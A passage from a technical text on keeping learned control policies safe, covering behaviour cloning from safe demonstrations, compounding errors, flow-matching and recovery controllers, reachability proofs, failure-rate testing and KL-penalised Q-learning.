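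## Fitting the policy to safe data

A policy fitted to a log can leave the safe set even if every logged run was safe and none involved a hidden risk. The usual way to fit one is *behaviour cloning*, which treats imitation as supervised learning, with each logged state as an input and the action taken there as its label.

### Behaviour cloning

For a log of N steps, the engineer works as follows:

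1. Set aside some runs for checking. These must be whole runs, because neighbouring steps within a run are almost identical.
2. Choose a form for the policy π_θ(a|s), such as a neural network with adjustable weights θ that outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian.
3. Calculate the loss L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ), which is low when the policy gives the logged actions a high probability.
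4. Adjust θ in small steps that lower the loss, and stop when the loss on the runs set aside no longer falls.

This is maximum-likelihood fitting, because the policy with the lowest loss makes the logged actions most probable. If the Gaussian has a fixed standard deviation, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the squared error, so the network learns the average logged action in each state.

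Leakage barely raises the maximum-likelihood loss. With plenty of data, the loss equals a constant plus the average of D(b ‖ π), where b is the policy that produced the log. This KL divergence takes the two policies in the opposite order from the KL penalty. If π puts a fraction ℓ of its probability on actions that b never takes and otherwise matches b, then D(b ‖ π) = −ln(1−ℓ). A leakage of one in a thousand therefore adds only 0.001 to the loss, although it makes a disallowed action likely over a long run. But the loss is infinite if π gives zero probability to a logged action, so maximum likelihood penalises a policy more for covering too few actions than for covering too many.

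### One Gaussian for two swerves

Half of the drivers in a log pass an obstacle 2 metres to the left of its centre and half pass it 2 metres to the right, each group with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. A car hits the obstacle if it passes within 1 metre of the centre, and it leaves the road beyond 3 metres. The single Gaussian that best fits these data has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 2 metres, so it makes driving straight at the obstacle the most likely action. A policy that samples from this Gaussian hits the obstacle in 38 per cent of attempts and leaves the road in another 14 per cent. A deterministic policy trained on squared error outputs the mean, so it hits the obstacle every time.

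A Gaussian also assigns probability to unsafe actions when the safe actions form a single group. Suppose drivers 11 metres from the wall at 10 m/s choose every allowed acceleration from −5 to 0 m/s² equally often. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.44, and it produces a forbidden acceleration in about 4 per cent of steps. Truncating the policy to the allowed range would prevent this, but an engineer relying on logged data often doesn't know that range.

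### Small errors and unfamiliar states

A cloned policy can also leave the safe set more gradually, because small errors carry it into states outside the logged data, where it makes more errors. The quadratic bound that Levine and colleagues illustrate, which grows as H²ε over H steps, comes from a 2010 analysis by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. Here ε is the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visits.

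The bound is useful for the platform robot, which has three possible moves and can match the demonstrator exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that it is much less useful for braking or steering. Suppose a policy has to learn a continuous function with a slope of at most 1 from 1,000 exact examples. It can get the typical error down to about 0.001, but in the worst case its action is still slightly wrong in practically every new state. Then ε is 1, and the bound does not rule out failure at every step.

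### Exponential growth of errors

Simchowitz and colleagues show that these slight errors can grow exponentially, even in conditions that look favourable. In their setting, the demonstrator and the machine are both smooth and deterministic. If two runs start slightly apart, or receive slightly different actions for a while, the difference between them shrinks exponentially, whether the demonstrator controls the machine or nobody does. The learner has only the demonstrations and doesn't know how the machine responds to actions.

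The main result concerns *simple* policies, which consist of a smooth mean action plus noise that doesn't depend on the state. This includes the usual Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which n demonstrations reduce the error in the demonstrated states to about n^(−s/k), where s measures the smoothness of the function to learn and k is its number of inputs. For every learning algorithm that returns a simple policy, however, some problem in the family has an expected extra cost over H steps of at least

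C · min{ 1.05ᴴ · n^(−s/k), 1/(ML²) }.

Here C is a constant, and L and M limit how steep and how curved the policy's mean can be. When H is 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130, and if s is 2 and k is 4, the learner needs about 17,000 times as many demonstrations to make up for it. The result applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning, because it depends only on the form of the policy.

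The proof uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations. In one instance, each machine has two coordinates, x and y. At each step, x becomes 1.5x + 0.75y + u in the first machine and −0.875x + 0.75y + u in the second, where u is the part of the action that affects x. Both demonstrators cancel the 0.75y term and keep x at zero, so the data contain examples of how to respond to y but not to a nonzero x.

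Near zero, a smooth policy that copies the demonstrated response has the form u = ax − 0.75y. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a in the first machine and by a − 0.875 in the second. For any a, x grows in size by at least 18 per cent per step in one of the machines, so an error of 1 millimetre becomes about 3 centimetres in 20 steps.

Both machines would stay stable if the policy did nothing. In the first machine, the link with y brings x back to zero, but the policy has removed this link by copying the demonstrator. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. The policy trained by ordinary cloning strayed farther as training went on, although its error on held-out data fell, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

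Errors also grow exponentially for a broader class of random policies with smooth means, up to a level that falls more slowly with extra data than the cloning error does. If the machine is unstable without control, errors can double at every step under any policy and any algorithm that uses only the demonstrations, growing from 1 millimetre to about a metre in ten steps.

These are all worst-case results, so they show that such machines exist but not that they are common. They also assume that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. An engineer with an accurate model can avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the model stable, although finding the best one may take a lot of computation.

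### Demonstrations with noise

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations cover the neighbourhood of each path densely enough. This requires the logged states at each step to have a probability density whose logarithm changes at a limited rate within a convex region, with few states near the edge or outside it. If the demonstrator also stabilises the machine (which need not be stable by itself), both policies are smooth, and the cloning error is small enough, the extra cost is at most proportional to H times the cloning error, plus a term for the states near or beyond the edge.

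In the two-machine example, a little variation in x would reveal the correct response. A program can create that variation by adding noise to the actions while the demonstrator drives, a method Laskey and colleagues proposed in 2017. The log should then contain both the action the demonstrator intended and the one the machine carried out. Cloning needs the intended action, which includes the correction for the last disturbance, while a Q-learner needs the executed action.

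Simchowitz and colleagues mention Gaussian noise as a way to get enough coverage, but the engineer must truncate it to the allowed range to keep the dataset safe. Truncated noise may still satisfy the coverage condition, which allows a few states to lie near the edge, but the noise varies least near the wall, where a late correction does the most harm.

Even with good coverage, a bound on average error can only limit the probability of leaving the safe set, not rule it out. For example, if the largest deviation in a run averages 1 centimetre and the demonstrator always stays at least 50 centimetres inside the safe set, the cloned policy leaves the set in at most 2 per cent of runs. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average.

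### Action chunks and random policies

Another remedy is *action chunking*. The policy predicts several actions at once, and the machine carries them out before the policy receives the state again. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, errors didn't grow exponentially when policies used chunks of four or eight actions. The researchers attribute this to the machine's stability, which lets errors fade while the policy isn't reacting to them. Chunking therefore isn't a remedy for an unstable machine. It also delays reactions to new events. With eight actions of 0.1 seconds each, a car at 10 m/s can travel 8 metres before reacting to a pedestrian.

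A policy can also avoid exponential growth in the average cost by acting randomly in a way that depends on the state. Suppose a deviation x becomes either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that chooses u = 1.1x or u = −1.1x with equal probability removes the deviation half of the time and otherwise multiplies its size by 2.2. If the deviation starts at 1 millimetre, its average size after ten steps is only 2.6 millimetres, but in one run in 1,024 it reaches 2.7 metres. Simchowitz and colleagues cap the cost, so such a rare excursion adds little to the average, but it may be a crash in a system that has to stay within a safe set.

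### Diffusion and flow models

A policy for the two swerves has to represent two separate groups of actions. The engineer could use a mixture of two Gaussians, which has an exact density. Diffusion and flow-matching models can represent more complicated sets of actions without the engineer choosing the number of groups. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. A flow-matching model learns a direction of movement from noise to action:

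1. Draw a noise value A₀, a logged action A₁ and a time t between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the point (1−t)A₀ + tA₁ on the straight line between them.
3. Train a network v to predict the direction A₁ − A₀ from this point, the time and the state.
4. To choose an action, draw new noise and follow v in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

In the obstacle example, a well-trained flow maps most negative noise values to the left swerve and most positive ones to the right. But its output changes continuously with the noise, so some noise values must map to the positions in between, including the obstacle. If noise values within 0.01 of zero end up at the obstacle, the policy hits it in 0.8 per cent of attempts. This is far better than 38 per cent, but the obstacle is still in the policy's support.

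Ding, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Imitation Learning via Potential Field-Guided Flow Matching*, push the flow away from such gaps. They estimate the density of the demonstrated actions by placing a small bump of probability on each one and adding up the bumps. At each step of generating an action, they add a push towards higher density and towards the region where density exceeds a threshold. The engineer doesn't have to describe the obstacles, because the method treats a place as dangerous if the demonstrators avoided it.

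Ding and colleagues tested the method in navigation and robot manipulation, in simulation and on real hardware, and report significantly fewer collisions than with the policies they compared it to. They don't prove that the policy avoids low-density regions, and exactly halfway between the two swerves, the pushes from the two sides cancel out. The density also depends only on the action, which makes sense if actions are positions to move to. It would work badly for accelerations, because an acceleration that is common on an open road may cause a crash near a wall.

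A hard cut-off rejects every action whose fitted density is below a threshold. With a mixture of two Gaussians that matches the swerves, a cut-off three standard deviations from each centre leaves only paths between 1.4 and 2.6 metres from the obstacle. It discards about 0.3 per cent of draws and removes the obstacle from the support. The cut-off fails with the single Gaussian because its density is highest at the obstacle.

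A strict cut-off can also remove the action that would prevent a crash. Emergency braking, for example, may be rare in a log because drivers seldom need it. A network can also give a high density to an action in a state unlike any in the log, so the engineer has to check whether the state is familiar as well as whether the action is likely. A cut-off guarantees safety only if every action it keeps is allowed, and density alone can't establish that.

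### Projecting towards safe actions during training

An engineer who has a safety filter for the machine can use it during training to correct the network. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) follow each training step towards the demonstrated actions with several steps towards the nearest safe actions. The finished policy runs without the filter. The demonstrated actions don't have to be safe, but every demonstrated state must be in the control-invariant set.

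A more common method adds a safety penalty to the cloning loss. Suppose a demonstrator accelerates at 1 m/s² in a state where the limit is 0. If the squared distance from the safe range has ten times the weight of the squared copying error, the loss is lowest at about 0.09 m/s². This still exceeds the limit, and no finite weight would bring it to zero.

With separate correction steps, the network can get closer to the limit without such a compromise. If each correction halves the distance to the safe range, eight corrections reduce a forbidden acceleration of 0.2 m/s² to less than 0.001 m/s². Cao and Borrelli prove that if each correction moves the network's actions consistently towards the safe ones, the distance shrinks geometrically and approaches zero as the number of corrections per round grows. They recalculate the safe targets before every correction because a network may be unable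 to reproduce a fixed set of targets exactly. The theorem applies only to the states in the training data.

In a test with a simulated racing car, the demonstrator was a controller that broke the safety limits in 31 of 120 runs without a safety filter and in none with one. The table shows how often the learned policies broke the limits without a filter.

| Training method | Runs with a violation | Mean lap time |
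|---|---|---|
| Cloning the original demonstrator | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Cloning the filtered demonstrator | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Safety penalty with its best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
| Separate corrections, targets fixed in each round | 44 of 720 (6.1%) | 5.142 s |
| Separate corrections, targets recalculated | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

The second row is the most relevant to safe datasets. The filtered demonstrator never broke a limit, but policies that copied it broke one in 1 run out of 15.

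Cao and Borrelli acknowledge that the conditions of their theorem did not hold in the race. Only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states in the correction steps needed correcting, and most of the resulting change in the network's output affected states that did not. They attribute the improvement to the training data, which was collected with DAgger, a method in which the learner drives and the demonstrator supplies the correct action for each state it reaches. The corrections changed where the learner drove, and so which examples it collected. When Cao and Borrelli used ordinary cloning to train a policy from scratch on data from a training run with corrections, it broke the limits in 13 of 360 runs, compared with 110 of 360 when the data came from an ordinary cloning run.

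The 1 per cent figure therefore comes from an interactive method, and we can infer little from it about fitting a fixed log. The learner also broke the limits in nearly every test run before the 90th of 300 training rounds, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real track.

### Recovery controllers built from demonstrations

A recovery controller leaves the cloned policy unchanged and intervenes when the robot is about to leave states similar to those in the demonstrations. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, build one for robot arms guided by a camera. They start from the demonstrated positions, generate many nearby ones, and use a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene to render what the camera would see from each. A position counts as safe if the object is visible and the image is similar enough to those in the demonstrations. Near the boundary of this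 set, a quadratic program changes the policy's action as little as possible while keeping the robot inside.

Ahmed and colleagues tested it with two diffusion policies. On a real robot arm sorting sweets, the success rate without added clutter rose from 55–70 per cent to 84–87 per cent. With unfamiliar starting positions, disturbances and distracting objects combined, one policy's success rate rose from 42 to 84 per cent.

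They call the result an "execution guarantee", meaning that the policy achieves its own best success rate from anywhere in the set. To argue for this, they assume that the arm can move in any direction and that a policy that can see and recognise its goal will eventually reach it. Even if both assumptions hold, the arm could knock something over on the way.

Two of the printed formulas also have problems. The safety score is the product of two non-negative numbers, and the algorithm accepts every position that scores at least zero, so it excludes nothing. The recovery constraint has the wrong sign and would push the arm outwards at the boundary. The code used in the experiments may well differ from the printed version, but the improvement is an experimental finding that does not follow from the proof.

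Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, add a measure of how well the gripper is placed and look further ahead. They train a function Q(s, a) to estimate the lowest safety score that the robot will have from now until the end of the task:

Q(s, a) = min{ h(s, a), γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) }

Here h is the current score, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. If Q is negative for the proposed action, the controller changes the action in small steps that raise Q, stopping when Q is no longer negative or after ten steps. Learning where Q becomes negative requires examples of failure. Ahmed and Begum got these from about 500 disturbed runs per task in a simulator built from photographs. About 40 per cent of the runs failed, so their safe set comes from more than safe demonstrations.

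On two tasks with moved and rotated objects, a flow-matching policy succeeded in 20 to 25 per cent of runs by itself and in all runs with the recovery controller. The runs included 200 simulated and 50 real ones per task. Even with 50 successes in 50 runs, the true failure rate could be nearly 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Some of the figures without recovery can't be exact, since 25 per cent of 50 runs is 12.5.

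Ahmed and Begum describe their assurance as empirical, not as a formal guarantee. It applies when objects are within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their demonstrated positions and the simulator is accurate enough. The simulator predicted success for some grasps that failed on the real robot. Their method currently works only with deterministic policies, so an engineer who wants a behaviour policy would have to add randomness and check the actions again.

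### Asking the demonstrator

If the demonstrator is still available, the policy can ask for help when the data don't determine what to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) develops this idea for a learner that can never restart after a mistake. The learner keeps a set of models of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those that have predicted the demonstrator's actions well. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.

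For example, suppose one plausible model of a driver assigns probability 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to coasting, and another assigns 0.6 to braking and 0.4 to swerving. The lowest probabilities across the two models are 0.6 for braking and zero for coasting and swerving. The learner therefore brakes with probability 0.6 and asks with the remaining 0.4.

If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the learner never chooses an action by itself that the demonstrator would never take, so leakage is exactly zero. If the learner asks the demonstrator with probability q, no action becomes more than 1 + q times as likely as under the demonstrator. Multiplying these factors over a run limits how much more likely any event can become. For instance, if the probabilities of asking sum to at most 3 in every run, a crash is at most e³ (about 20) times as likely as with the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues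 prove a bound of this kind for unlikely events, and also prove that the learner asks less and less often.

The proof requires the correct model to be in the set from the start and to remain plausible. Comparing every model in a large set is usually impractical, so engineers often train a few neural networks on the same data and check whether they disagree. However, disagreement can be a very poor predictor of failure. Ahmed and Begum trained five flow-matching policies that differed only in their random starting values, and used the variation in the policies' actions to predict failure. This method scored 0.525, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the policies tended to agree on the same wrong action.

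The demonstrator must also answer in time. A car at 10 m/s travels 20 metres while a person takes two seconds to respond. The engineer therefore needs a backup policy that keeps the car safe during the wait, and must set the threshold for asking so that the car asks while it still has room to use that policy.

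## Testing whether the policy stays inside

An engineer can check a finished behaviour policy by proof or by sampling. A proof covers every run that a model of the machine allows. Sampling means running the policy many times, which can only put an upper bound on how often it fails.

### Proof by reachable sets

A proof usually starts from a box of possible initial states. A program computes a region certain to contain every state the machine can be in one step later, then repeats the calculation from that region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls this sequence of regions a forward reachable tube. If every region lies inside the safe set, no run of that length from the box can be unsafe.

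The regions are larger than the true ones because exact calculation is intractable for a neural network that controls a nonlinear machine. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Straight lines are easy to carry through the next layer, so if the input can be anywhere from −1 to 3, the program can replace this bent line with the area between two straight lines, for example 0 below and 0.75 × (input + 1) above.

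Suppose the braking car is 11 to 11.2 metres from the wall and moving at 9.9 to 10 m/s, and the bounds show that the network brakes at 1 to 3 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 9.9 m/s at most and is at least 10.005 metres from the wall. It needs no more than 9.8 metres to stop, so the whole box is still in the control-invariant set.

This calculation combines the shortest distance with the weakest braking, although the network may brake hardest when the car is closest. Such errors can accumulate until the box touches the wall even though no real run does. The result is then inconclusive and doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

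In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce these errors by tracking how states at different steps depend on each other, and by splitting regions where the bounds are too loose. In one test, with six state variables, a car follows another that brakes abruptly. The policy, a network with five layers of 20 ReLU units, must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. Their program took half a second on one workstation to prove the policy safe over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds for a whole box of starting states. CORA, an established program for such proofs, took 60.4 seconds.

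Larger problems are still difficult. None of the six programs that Akinwande and colleagues compared could certify a quadrotor with 12 state variables. None could certify a docking spacecraft with only four state variables either, so size is not the only obstacle.

The cruise-control proof covers five seconds of a discrete-time model. For a guarantee that covers runs of any length, an engineer can instead prove that one step from any state in the control-invariant set ends inside the set. If the policy is random, the proof has to cover every action the policy can take. Truncated noise can be treated as a bounded disturbance, but clipped Gaussian noise covers the whole actuator range, so the proof would fail near the set's boundary.

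### How many clean runs are enough

If a policy fails in a share p of runs, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the engineer wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that p is below one in a thousand. A policy that fails exactly that often must then have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The engineer therefore needs 2,995 runs without a failure, which takes about three weeks of continuous testing at ten minutes per run. After n runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the exact bound for 20 such runs as 13.9 per cent.

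A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 runs. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which works for any number of failures. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is the failure rate that would give a 5 per cent chance of seeing no more failures than were observed.

Robotics tests are usually much smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that the TRI LBM Team runs each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots and 200 times in simulation. Even with no failures, these runs support upper bounds on the failure rate no lower than 5.8 per cent on real robots and 1.5 per cent in simulation.

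The runs must also be independent samples of the conditions in the claim. Suppose the car completes 50 runs without failure on each of 60 road surfaces. That makes 3,000 runs, but only 60 independent samples for a claim about new surfaces. Up to 4.9 per cent of surfaces could still cause a failure within 50 runs.

Repeating the test until the policy passes also weakens the result. If an engineer makes a small change after every failed test but the failure rate stays at one in a thousand, the policy has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

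### Calibrating a learned safety value

A learned safety value estimates how close a run from a given state will come to failure. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, learn one from logged data, with negative values meaning safe. The estimate contains errors, so they lower the threshold from zero to some δ and count a state as safe only if its value is below δ. A method based on conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to measure a model's errors, tests whether δ is low enough:

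1. Draw N states at random from those with a value below δ.
2. Run the finished policy from each state and count the runs that become unsafe.
3. Accept δ if so few unsafe runs would have a probability of at most β when a share ε of the states is unsafe.

With no unsafe runs, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which is the zero-failure bound. Calibration therefore doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, but it does identify the starting states that the claim covers. Some runs may fail, so the engineer will usually need a simulator.

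The guarantee limits the share of unsafe states in the region but does not certify that any particular state is safe. The unsafe states could all lie near the boundary, where a policy optimized for reward may spend most of its time.

Tayal and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the threshold δ is fixed in advance, but their algorithm chooses it using the same states that it then counts. Any sample would appear to have no violations if δ were set just below the lowest value among the unsafe states, so the chosen δ needs a test on fresh states. Tayal and colleagues kept δ at zero in four of six tasks and lowered it to −0.04 and −0.07 in the other two. They don't report N, ε or β, so we can't tell how strong the guarantees are.

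Many conformal methods give a weaker guarantee, because they reach the stated coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with 100 calibration runs and a target of 95 per cent, the actual coverage falls short for 43.6 per cent of calibration sets. The usual method here sets its margin at the fifth-largest error. Using the second-largest instead reduces the chance of a shortfall to 3.7 per cent.

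Calibration also depends on the policy that produced the runs. Huang and colleagues simulated a system with five state variables and used two methods to calibrate regions directly on the states it visited. The regions contained about 98 per cent of new runs under the original policy. When the researchers changed the starting states and the controller to push the system towards its limits, coverage fell to 66.7 per cent with one method and 11.3 per cent with the other. Regions based on a predictive model's errors were about six times as large but still contained nearly every run, because those errors depended much less on the controller.

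### Why a low failure rate does not carry over

A learner that improves on a behaviour policy b changes how often each action occurs. The failure probability of the improved policy π is the sum, over all failing runs, of

P_b(run) × Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ),

where the product runs over the steps. If π may double an action's probability at each of 20 steps, the product can reach 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

The worst case can happen. Suppose a motor overheats only if it runs at full power for 20 steps in a row, and policy b chooses full or half power with equal probability at each step of a 20-step run. The motor then overheats in about one run in a million, so b has a 99.7 per cent chance of passing a 2,995-run test. A policy that always chooses full power only doubles b's probability of choosing it at each step, but overheats the motor in every run.

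The engineer would need about 3 billion clean runs of b to show, by testing b alone, that any such π fails less than once in a thousand runs. The earlier proof that safety passes to any policy within the support avoids this problem, because a failure probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

An engineer who can't show that unsafe actions have zero probability needs to set an explicit limit on reweighting. If reweighting can make each action at most 1 per cent more likely, the probability of failure can grow by at most 22 per cent over 20 steps, but by a factor of up to about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. The limit should therefore apply to the product of the probability ratios over a whole run.

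A limit on the KL divergence is much weaker because it restricts only the average logarithm of this product. If b fails once in a million runs and the divergence over a whole run is at most 1, the improved policy can fail in about 9.5 per cent of runs.

### What to report

The basic figure to report is the share of unsafe runs, along with the number of runs and the upper bound on that share. The report should also give the size of the violations, which for the car is the speed at which it hit the wall. The typical and worst speeds among the crashes are more useful than an average over all runs, which would mix frequent light bumps with rare fast crashes.

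The engineer can also learn about safety from clean runs by recording the lowest spare distance, d − v²/10, in each one. Suppose two policies both complete 2,995 clean runs at speeds of up to 10 m/s, one always with at least 1.5 metres to spare and the other often with only 2 centimetres. Brakes that are 10 per cent weaker lengthen the stopping distance by up to 1.1 metres, and only the first policy has room for that.

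If the engineer knows the allowed actions, the report should include the leakage, which is the probability that the policy takes a disallowed action. This can be calculated from the policy's density in the states it visited. A leakage of one in a billion would almost never show up in tests, but the policy could still take a disallowed action.

A policy that stops immediately can have a perfect safety record. GS and colleagues therefore count a run as a failure if the policy either misses its goal or breaks the safety limit. A behaviour policy may perform the task badly but must be safe, so it is more useful to report missed goals and safety violations separately. *ROBOGATE* (2026) sets five thresholds for robots that pick up objects, including a success rate of at least 92 per cent and no collisions. A policy must meet all five, so a high success rate can't make up for a collision.

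Finally, the engineer should repeat the tests under disturbed conditions, such as weaker brakes, a slope or delayed measurements. GS and colleagues add noise to the sensors and actuators at a grid of strengths and certify each combination separately, which shows where the policy can operate. With 25 combinations, a policy that is slightly too unsafe in all of them has a 72 per cent chance of passing at least one test at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing this chance to 5 per cent takes 6,212 clean runs per combination instead of 2,995.

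### Switching to a backup policy

A runtime switch can stop an unsafe action before the machine carries it out. At each step, a monitor runs the earlier backup-set check on the proposed action. If the action passes, the machine carries it out; otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. If the model is accurate and the run starts in the backup set, the combined policy keeps the machine in that set.

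Until the switch first activates, the run is the same as it would be without a switch. Any run that would have left the backup set must activate the switch, so the share of runs with at least one activation is an upper limit on the failure rate of the policy alone. For example, the policy alone might crash in three of 3,000 runs, while with the switch the engineer sees activations in 30 runs and no crashes. Later activations in the same run are harder to interpret, because the backup policy has already changed the run's course.

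A high activation rate can also mean that the backup set is too small, for example because the backup policy brakes at only half strength. Yun and colleagues found that learned backup policies produced substantially larger sets than hand-designed ones, which should reduce unnecessary activations.

If the rate rises over time, the brakes may be wearing out or the conditions may have changed. If it is zero, the policy may be very safe or the monitor may be broken. The engineer should therefore deliberately propose unsafe actions to check that the switch works.

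The rate also matters for later learning. Once the switch replaces actions, the data come from the combined policy, so a KL penalty that uses the original policy's density is wrong in states where the backup policy acted. A policy that learns from these data also needs the switch when it runs, unless something else prevents it from taking the blocked actions.

### Acceptance checklists

For a policy derived from a controller:

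- The control-invariant set allows for the actuator limits, delays, the length of a time step and the worst expected disturbance.
- The sampling code gives disallowed actions a probability of exactly zero, and any fallback action is itself allowed.
- A reachability proof, or a number of clean runs fixed in advance, covers the intended starting states and disturbances.
- The runtime switch, if there is one, blocks unsafe actions that the engineer proposes on purpose.

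For a policy fitted to safe data:

- The engineer knows how people or programs collected the log, and whether anyone removed failed runs or intervened.
- A hard cut-off or a runtime switch blocks actions outside the allowed set, and the engineer has checked that set by some means other than the density of the data.
- The policy completes the required number of clean runs from new starting states.
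- Any learned safety value passes its test on fresh states, and the report gives N, ε and β.
- If the engineer can't show that disallowed actions have zero probability, the next learner has a limit on how much it can reweight a whole run.

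## Raising reward without leaving the support

The learner next uses the data from a safe but slow behaviour policy to train a faster one. The faster policy inherits this safety only if it gives zero probability to every action the behaviour policy never takes. Some methods enforce this condition exactly, while others enforce it approximately or replace it with a penalty.

### The KL-penalised target

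In ordinary Q-learning, the highest Q-value in the next state may belong to an action nobody has tried. Safe-Support Q-Learning, the method of Lim and colleagues, replaces the highest value with the best compromise between value and closeness to the behaviour policy b:

y = r + γ max_π { Σ π(a) Q(s′, a) − λ D(π ‖ b) }.

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all probability distributions over actions, and λ is the weight on the penalty for differing from b. If s′ ends the run, the target is r.

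The program doesn't have to search for the best π. Let Z be the sum of b(a) exp(Q(s′, a)/λ) over all actions, and let

π*(a) = b(a) exp(Q(s′, a)/λ) / Z.

The expression in braces then equals λ ln Z − λ D(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same, so the best choice is π*. This gives the target in its log-sum-exp form:

y = r + γλ ln Σ b(a) exp(Q(s′, a)/λ).

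The term after γ lies between the average Q-value under b and the highest Q-value among the actions b can take. Suppose the platform robot's behaviour policy drives ahead from the start with probability 0.8 and shifts to the edge lane with probability 0.2, and that these actions have Q-values of −20 and −11. The average is −18.2. The effect of λ is as follows:

| λ | Value used in the target | Probability that π* shifts to the edge lane |
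|---|---|---|
| 50 | −18.1 | 23% |
| 5 | −16.5 | 60% |
| 1 | −12.6 | 99.95% |

With a small λ, the policy almost always takes the better action. The value is still 1.6 below −11 because b takes that action only one time in five.

If b chooses all actions equally often, the target differs only by a constant from that of soft Q-learning, an algorithm that rewards randomness. Lim and colleagues therefore describe soft Q-learning as a special case of their method.

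Lim and colleagues also prove that, with finitely many states and actions, exactly one set of Q-values satisfies the equation. Suppose two tables of Q-values differ by at most c in any entry. Their log-sum-exp terms then also differ by at most c, and their targets by at most γc. Recalculating both tables therefore multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, so two different tables cannot both remain unchanged. They expect the version that learns from single steps to converge too, but omit the proof.

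### Training the values before the policy

Lim and colleagues train the Q-function first, then freeze it and derive the policy. The targets for the Q-function depend only on b and Q, so errors in the policy can't enter them, as they can in the many algorithms that train the two together. If the actions are discrete, the second stage needs no training, since π* follows directly from the formula.

With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral. The program estimates it by drawing actions from the behaviour policy and averaging exp(Q/λ) over them. If the best actions together have a probability of 1 per cent, 50 draws miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time, and the target is then too low.

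The formula for π* contains the same kind of integral, so Lim and colleagues approximate π* with a Gaussian policy that has a mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation. For a behaviour policy with mean μ_b(s) and fixed noise σ, the loss is the average of

(μ(s) + w − μ_b(s))² / (2σ²) − Q(s, μ(s) + w) / λ,

where w is the new policy's own noise. The first term penalises distance from the old mean and the second favours high values.

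This loss doesn't include the limits on allowed actions. Suppose the braking car is moving at 10 m/s, 11 metres from the wall, where the allowed accelerations run from −5 to 0 m/s². The behaviour policy has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the estimated value rises by g for each extra m/s² of acceleration, the loss is lowest at a mean of −2 + g/λ. If g is 2λ, the new mean is 0, so half of the sampled accelerations are positive and therefore forbidden.

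The states used in this loss can cause a further problem. In the online version, Lim and colleagues draw them from a Gaussian centred on zero instead of using the states that b visited. This choice matters because a real network shares its weights between states, so it can't minimise the loss separately in each one as a sufficiently flexible network could. The Q-values are also guesses in states that b never visited.

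CartPole, the pole-balancing task, measures the pole's angle in radians, so the 9-degree safety limit is 0.157. If the Gaussian had a standard deviation of 1, about 88 per cent of the states drawn from it would be unsafe. Lim and colleagues don't give the standard deviation they used. Their offline version avoids this problem by drawing states from the safe dataset.

### Results on FrozenLake and CartPole

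Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake and CartPole, with five random seeds in each setting. On the 4×4 lake, they used a hand-written behaviour policy that never moves into a hole and favours the best route, and another fitted to safe runs. They also trained ordinary Q-learning with the same behaviour policies. Both learners reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy, and the KL-penalised one learned faster and varied less between seeds.

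This test doesn't show whether the penalty would stop the learner from choosing an untried dangerous action. On the lake, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, even for falling into a hole. The learner never updates the values of moves into holes, so they stay at zero, which happens to be correct. For the platform robot, as explained earlier, a value of zero would make the untried turn into the drop look like the best action.

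In CartPole, the reward is 1 for every step, up to 500. Lim and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a PID controller and added randomness for exploration. They fitted a second behaviour policy to a log of safe runs by the PID controller. The comparison included four methods for both kinds of action:

- DQN is Q-learning with a neural network.
- CQL lowers the values of actions missing from the data.
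- IQL estimates values using only logged actions.
- BCQ chooses among actions that resemble the logged ones.

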